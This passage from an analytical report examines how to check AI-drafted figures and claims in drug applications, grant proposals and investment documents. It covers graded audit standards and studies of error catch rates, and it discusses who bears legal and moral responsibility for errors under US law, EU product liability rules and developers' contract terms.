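| Independent recalculation | Arithmetic mistakes, wrong formulas, results that nobody can reproduce | Wrong inputs, a badly chosen method |
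| Checklist of required content | Missing items that are on the list | Missing items that are not on the list, poor emphasis, false content |
| Second model | Many changed or added facts, contradictions between distant pages | Omissions, errors it shares with the first model, which faults matter most |
| Blind human judgement, made before seeing the output | Wrong conclusions, poor emphasis, answers that a reader might otherwise accept | Small errors in a long text, anything the expert also gets wrong |

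Recalculation is most useful if the second person starts from the original data. If she only reruns the model's spreadsheet, she will repeat any mistake in its structure. Blind judgement takes the most time from experts, so it is best kept for the few questions that determine the decision.

A second model is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had leading models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, including 22 of the 29 that the best one missed. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which are likely to add up when a reviewer combines several systems' output.

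Suppose two models each catch 60% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 16% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 40% get past both and the second model has added nothing. Several conditions make shared errors more likely:

- The models come from the same developer or learned from much the same data.
- Both receive the same faulty input, such as a mistaken doctor's note or a badly scanned table.
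- The second model reads the first one's answer and explanation before it looks at the source.
- The error is of a kind that most models handle poorly, such as an omission.

A company can reduce the overlap by using a model from another developer and having it extract each figure from the original source before comparing the results. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents that reviewed another agent's verdicts did better than that agent had done alone, even when the reviewer was the weaker of the two. The researchers concluded that the available evidence limited the results more than the reviewer's skill did.

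A person and a model may make the same mistakes less often than two models do. In the *DeepFact* experiment, the first agent was wrong about 29% of the claims the specialists got wrong and 26% of those they got right, so the agent's mistakes were almost unrelated to the specialists'. This is a good argument for combining a person and a model, with the person answering first.

The number of errors found also depends heavily on the model and what it can read. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested several systems on 177 errors inserted into astrophysics papers. The strongest single general model found about 62% and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 40.7%, while two openly available models tuned for reviewing found at most 2.3%. The Stanford tool was the most lenient reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where both agents cited its favourable verdict in their final reports. A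 company should therefore choose its second model before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the most favourable review.

Queen and colleagues measured how much access to the research record helps a model find false claims. They altered 25 of 50 claims from an AI agent's research and had GPT-5.6 Sol look for the false ones. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of false claims found with the share of flagged claims that were false. The model scored 0.965 with the full research record and 0.268 with only the list of claims. A second model that sees only the finished document is therefore a poor substitute for one that can open the sources.

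### A graded audit standard

These results support different checks for different claims, depending on what would happen if a claim were wrong. The standard below has three grades.

| Grade | When it applies | Minimum check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | An error would not change the decision or harm anyone | Software looks up every reference, and a person traces a random sample of 300 claims | Arithmetic for the error limit, inference for the sample size |
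| Supporting | Several errors together could change the decision | A person traces every claim and completes a checklist of required content, and a second model with access to the sources raises objections | Evidence on what model reviewers find and miss, inference for the combination |
| Decisive | One error could change the decision or harm someone | Two people separately check every claim and whether it fits the question, one of them recalculates the results, and an expert records her judgement before seeing the model's | Evidence on catch rates and automation bias, inference for the number of checkers |

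Existing rules provide part of the framework but none of the numbers. The FDA, for example, ties the evidence needed for a model to the model's risk. In US drug manufacturing, the quality unit must still approve documents in the lower grades, so a company can use sampling to support that approval but not to replace it.

Grading the claims keeps the work manageable. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 claims are decisive, 340 are supporting and 1,600 are background. If two people each spend ten minutes on every decisive claim, they need 20 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, tracing the supporting claims takes about 28 hours and tracing the background sample takes 25. The total is 73 hours, compared with 167 for tracing all 2,000 claims once. Recalculation, the checklist and the expert's own judgement take extra time.

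The file should also record what the reviewer verified, what information she saw and how her accuracy was tracked, so that someone else can judge the check later. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, relays the criticism that developers often cite a "human in the loop" without specifying these details.

| What to record | Why it helps | Basis |
|---|---|---|
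| Model, version and date | Staff can find other files that a faulty version may have affected | FINRA's suggestion to brokers, inference elsewhere |
| The exact documents supplied to the model | An auditor can tell a model's mistake from a gap in its sources | FDA and EMA's principle of traceable data, evidence from the audit experiment |
| Prompts and the unedited output | An auditor can see what staff asked for and what they received | FINRA's suggestion to brokers, inference elsewhere |
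| Changes to the output, and who made them | An auditor can see whether a person or the model introduced an error | Inference |
| The checker, her qualifications, and what she saw before judging | An auditor can tell whether her judgement was independent | Draft Annex 22 for records of reviews, inference for the order |
| The checks, the number of claims and how she chose them, the errors found, and her score on planted errors | An auditor can calculate how many errors may remain | Arithmetic and inference |

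None of the texts named in the table is binding, so most of this record rests on good practice, not on a legal requirement.

Auditors can miss errors even when the record is complete, because the evidence can be hard to find. In the experiment by Queen and colleagues, AI auditors also searched the records of two other research systems. For one system, they noticed in only three of six audits that a data-coverage figure had been raised from 44.3% to 58.7% in a report, because the data summary referred to another file for the true value. For the other, they failed in all three audits to notice that a warning about reusing test data had been removed, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Each claim in a decision file should therefore link directly to the passage or calculation that supports it.

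The checker should read that passage before the model's account of how it reached the claim. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found in user studies that seeing an agent's steps gave people useful context but could also give them a reason to rely on the agent too much.

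## Who answers for an error

Since no check catches every error, some wrong figures will reach regulators, funders and investors. Suppose a drug company has a model draft the toxicology summary for an IND. According to the study report, rats tolerated 20 mg of the drug per kilogram of body weight, while 60 mg damaged their livers. The draft gives 60 mg as the NOAEL, the highest dose without harmful effects. A medical writer edits the draft and misses the mistake, a company official signs the application, and the FDA lets the trial go ahead. Because the company calculated the first human dose from the wrong figure, volunteers receive three times as much as they should, and one suffers liver damage.

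The vendor of the drafting tool, the developer of the model inside it, and the FDA also contributed to this error, along with the writer, the official and the company. US law puts most of the responsibility on the company.

### What the company and its official sign

The sponsor submits an IND with Form 1571. On the form, the sponsor must name the people who will evaluate safety information during the trial, and its authorised representative must sign (FDA, 2023). If a contractor runs the study, the sponsor must also list the obligations it has transferred to the contractor. Under FDA rules, any obligation missing from that list stays with the sponsor. A firm that only sells drafting software takes on none of these obligations.

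A later application to sell the drug needs Form 356h, on which a "Responsible Official" certifies compliance with the law, according to the instructions from FDA (2024). The official also certifies that someone has reviewed the data and information, and that they are true and accurate to the best of the official's knowledge. An official who honestly believed a wrong figure has not made a false certification of accuracy. But if the company submitted a model's draft that nobody had read, the certification of review would be false even if every number were right. The form does not specify how thorough the review must be.

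FDA can act against the company without proving that anyone was at fault. It can terminate an IND that contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits required material information. It can also refuse or withdraw approval of a drug if the application contains an untrue statement of a material fact. A fact is material if it could influence the agency's decision, as a NOAEL could.

Punishing a person for a false statement is much harder. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to give the federal government materially false information, but only if the person acts "knowingly and willfully". The maximum prison sentence is normally five years, and FDA's *Exporter's Certification Statement* (2024) lists fines of up to $250,000. The writer and the official both believed the figure, so neither committed this crime. The official would be in serious trouble if she had noticed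 the conflict with the study report and signed anyway. Courts can also treat someone as knowing a fact if she thought it was probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. Knowing only that models make mistakes is unlikely to be enough to count as knowledge that the figure was false.

*Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that sending the FDA false AI-generated data without independent verification may be a material misrepresentation "irrespective of intent". It cites the section of US drug law that lists prohibited acts, such as selling an adulterated drug. Some of these offences do not require intent, but the list does not seem to include a general ban on honest mistakes in drug applications. The warning is therefore better read as advice to verify the data than as settled law.

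The FDA also missed the error, but the volunteer would find it very hard to sue the agency. The US government accepts liability for much ordinary carelessness by its employees, but not for decisions that involve policy judgement. A claim could succeed if FDA staff had skipped a step that the law required. The company can't use the agency's review as an excuse. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), which concerned an FDA-approved drug label, the Supreme Court held that the manufacturer remains responsible for the label's content.

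The volunteer's most promising claim is therefore against the company. In an ordinary negligence case, she would have to show that it had been careless, which would be fairly easy if nobody had compared the NOAEL with the study report.

### When careless use of a model is reckless

Suppose a university scientist copies the wrong figure into an NIH application for a related study. The university's authorised official certifies that the application is true, complete and accurate to the best of her knowledge. She usually knows nothing about toxicology, so the university must also get a written assurance from the scientist.

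The False Claims Act may apply if the application wins a grant. This civil law makes people and institutions liable for up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties, if they knowingly use false claims to obtain federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that reckless disregard covers someone who is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a claim is false and submits it anyway.

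An institution may pay far more for false data than the person who produced it. Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle allegations that it had used falsified research data to obtain and keep federal grants. The allegations concerned data that a member of the laboratory staff had made up, so the case is a poor guide to how honest reliance on a model would be treated.

Researchers can also face a finding of misconduct. The US health department (HHS) revised its rule in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which has applied since 1 January 2026 to institutions that seek or receive its research funding. Universities had until 30 April 2026 to submit matching policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*. The rule does not cover FDA's own work on research integrity, so it would not normally apply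 to the company's original mistake.

Misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the conduct must also depart significantly from accepted practice in the field, and the researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The revised rule is the first to define these three terms. A researcher acts *recklessly* by proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". The law firm Hinckley Allen says this definition follows a judge's recommended decision in a 2018 misconduct case.

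National Law Review reports that the department first proposed a stricter definition of recklessness, acting "without proper caution despite a known risk". A scientist who checked a model's draft too quickly could have been reckless under that wording, but under the final definition even a poor check may be enough to show that she was not indifferent. It is uncertain how investigators will apply the final definition to language models, but it suggests the following results.

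| What the scientist did with the model's draft | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Compared every figure with its source and overlooked one mistake | Honest error |
| Checked a few figures, found them correct and trusted the rest | Careless, but probably not reckless |
| Checked a few figures, found mistakes and sent the rest unchecked | Probably reckless |
| Checked nothing, although she knew that models make up figures | Probably reckless |
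| Checked nothing and did not know that models make up figures | Unclear, because the risk has to be "known" |

It is becoming hard to believe that someone didn't know AI tools can fabricate references. NIH warned applicants about this in July 2025, so an NIH applicant who claims ignorance will have to explain why she had not read the agency's notice.

Invented references are harder to classify than wrong figures. The rule defines fabrication as making up data or results, and falsification includes changing or omitting them. A changed no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) fits the definition of falsification. A citation to a nonexistent study fits the definition of fabrication if the scientist uses it to report a result, but perhaps not if it only supports a remark about the history of the field.

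A finding of research misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice, so if most laboratories stopped checking what models write, a scientist could argue that she had done the same as everyone else. Funders and journals can prevent this by stating what checks they expect. Crowell & Moring's *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct* says that the new definition may make supervisors more accountable. For example, a professor who submits text under her own name, knowing that her students pasted it in unchecked, would have trouble denying indifference.

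### What developers promise their customers

The company in the example probably has a contract with the vendor of its drafting tool, and the vendor has one with the model's developer. These contracts and the developers' usage policies pass most of the responsibility for checking to the customer.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 sets special requirements for high-risk uses, such as healthcare decisions and investment advice, but only when the output goes to consumers. A qualified professional must review the output before anyone releases it or finalizes the decision, and the customer must disclose the use of AI. These requirements don't seem to cover an IND summary, which goes to a regulator, or an investment memo, which goes to a committee.

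OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including medicine and finance, without human review. The drug company complies because its writer and official both see the draft. Like FDA's form, the policy does not specify how carefully they must review it.

The two developers' standard business terms matter more financially. Under both, the customer must judge whether output is accurate enough for its purpose and whether a person should review it. Both developers limit their total liability, in most cases to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. They promise to defend business customers against claims that the output infringes copyright, but make no similar promise about factual errors. They revise these terms often, and large customers can negotiate their own, so a company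 should check its current contract.

Suppose the drug company pays the vendor $300,000 a year, and the failed trial costs $30 million. If the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the company could recover at most 1% of its loss, and only if it could prove that the vendor broke the contract. A vendor that promised only a draft for expert review would reply that it supplied one. Clients of consulting firms can do somewhat better, since Deloitte repaid about 22% of its fee to the Australian government.

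There is a reasonable argument for making the company bear the loss. It has the rat study report and can check the NOAEL in a minute, and bearing the loss gives it a reason to do so. The developer has never seen the study and does not know that anyone will use the draft to set a human dose.

The argument is weaker for errors that only the vendor or developer can easily detect. If a model update makes the tool omit more results from control groups, each customer sees only its own drafts, while the vendor could test the old and new versions on the same set of reports. A buyer could ask for advance notice of model changes, the results of such tests, and a higher liability cap if the vendor fails to provide them. The Crowell & Moring alert calls review by a qualified person the "legal and regulatory backstop" for AI-generated evidence. That accurately describes the law, but relying on this review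 gives vendors little reason to reduce the errors that reach the reviewer.

### What an injured patient can claim in Europe

The contracts bind only the companies that signed them, so the cap does not limit an injured patient's claim. In Europe, the patient will also have a stronger claim under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set that date, a day earlier than in the original text. Older products stay under the previous rules.

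Suppose another model-drafted summary overstates the safe dose for people with weak kidneys, and the company repeats the figure on the drug's label. A patient who follows the label and suffers harm must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its labelling when deciding this. It makes no difference whether a model or an employee wrote the label.

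The company would have few defences. It can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, but here the correct dose was in the company's own study report. It can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the software vendor. Patients also keep their rights under some countries' older liability systems for medicines, such as Germany's.

The patient may not know how the error arose, so the directive helps her with evidence. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and it will presume a defect if the company fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company may try to rebut either presumption. Crowell & Moring describe this more broadly, as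 a presumption against any manufacturer that can't explain how its AI system reached an output, but the directive still requires the patient to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The patient could also try to sue the vendor or the model's developer, since the EU directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. But under one of the directive's recitals, which guide courts in interpreting it, information is not a product. Faulty software that makes a pump deliver too much of a drug is clearly a defective product, but if a drafting tool writes a wrong number in a document, the vendor can argue that the number is only information and that it sold the tool to experts who were supposed to check it. Until courts decide such a case, the patient would do better to sue the drug company.

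The company might then want to recover the money from the vendor. It can use the directive to do so only if the vendor is also liable to the patient. Otherwise it has to rely on their contract, which caps how much it can recover.

The directive protects only individuals, not companies or universities. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* confirms that the new rules do not help companies bring suits. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Those who qualify can also claim the resulting financial losses, such as wages lost during an illness.

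An investment fund that loses $100 million because of a wrong success rate in a memo therefore has no claim. A private investor is a natural person, but she has no claim either, because losing money on shares is neither an injury nor damage to property. Both have to rely on their contracts and on the duties an adviser owes a client. A scientist whose proposal a screening model wrongly rejects has lost a chance of funding, which is not on the list of covered harms either. If a faulty program destroyed her research data, she would still have no claim, because she uses the data for work.

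The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on someone's fault, might have helped some of these people. It would have made evidence about high-risk AI systems easier to obtain and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that the fault had caused the system's output. According to Covington & Burling, it would have applied to a wider range of harm, including discrimination and purely financial loss. A rejected applicant would still have had to show that the funder was at fault and that national law compensates people for a lost chance. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

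The EU's AI Act regulates how companies develop and use AI but gives injured people no right to compensation. It also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. A drug company's in-house model for predicting which molecules are toxic could qualify. A general-purpose language model is not exempt when a scientist uses it to draft a grant application, because its developer built it for many other purposes.

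### Whether the signatory deserves the blame

The company can pay damages, but its managers may still look for a person to blame, and the official who signed is an obvious choice. Blaming the official could be unfair, according to two well-known arguments.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap* in a 2004 paper of that name. People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because that person can predict and control it. Matthias argued that nobody can fully predict a machine that learns, so blaming its maker or operator would be unjust. The machine cannot take the blame either, which leaves nobody responsible.

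In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She worries that when a highly automated system fails, the person nearest the accident may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot switched itself off after sensors failed, leaving the pilots a few minutes to understand a confusing situation, and much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

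For drug applications, the law mostly closes Matthias's "responsibility gap", because the sponsor answers for the application however unpredictable its software is. Elish's concern, that people get blamed for automated failures they had little control over, is harder to dismiss. The law requires a human signature and the developers' terms require human judgement, so everyone else can blame the person who provided them.

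The usual reply is that an official signing a document has more control than a pilot in an emergency, because a draft does nothing until someone uses it. She can read what the model has written, compare it with the sources and refuse to sign, so she does not need to predict what it will write. This is a good answer to Matthias, whose argument depends on prediction. It answers Elish only if the official has enough time, the right expertise and access to the sources.

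Purolea's owner was free to reject whatever her AI agents wrote, but she knew too little about manufacturing rules to see what was missing. It is still fair to hold her responsible, because she chose to make drugs without learning the rules or hiring someone who knew them. An employee whose manager tells her to sign documents outside her field has a much better excuse.

Time and access improve a check but don't make it reliable. Even the specialists in the *DeepFact* experiment misjudged about four in ten of the hidden claims. So an official who does everything the company could reasonably ask will still approve some errors. It is fair to blame her for skipping a check she had agreed to do, but not for failing to catch every error. In the IND example, the NOAEL determined the first human dose, so the company could have asked two people to check it separately. If the company assigned only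 one, the managers who made that decision deserve more of the blame than the person who missed the error.

Omissions put the signatory in an even weaker position. She can refuse to sign, but she has no way of knowing that she should unless someone has listed the content required from the reports.

The rules for AIM-NASH require a pathologist to accept scores that differ from her own by one point, yet FDA holds her fully responsible for the final interpretation. She therefore answers for scores she believes are wrong and is not allowed to change. Of the cases considered here, this is the closest to a moral crumple zone. The sponsor could make the arrangement fairer by recording her own score next to the model's and accepting responsibility for the difference.

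A reviewer can also be formally free to refuse but under pressure to approve. An official who has two days to approve a summary of 10,000 pages is allowed to refuse, but doing so would delay the trial and perhaps damage her career. A company can find out whether its reviewers feel free to object by counting how often they send drafts back. Suppose one draft in ten contains a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of them. They should then return about six drafts in 100, and the chance of their returning none would be only about 0.2%. If they did return none, the company would have to conclude either that its drafts are much better than it thought or that its reviewers are signing without checking.
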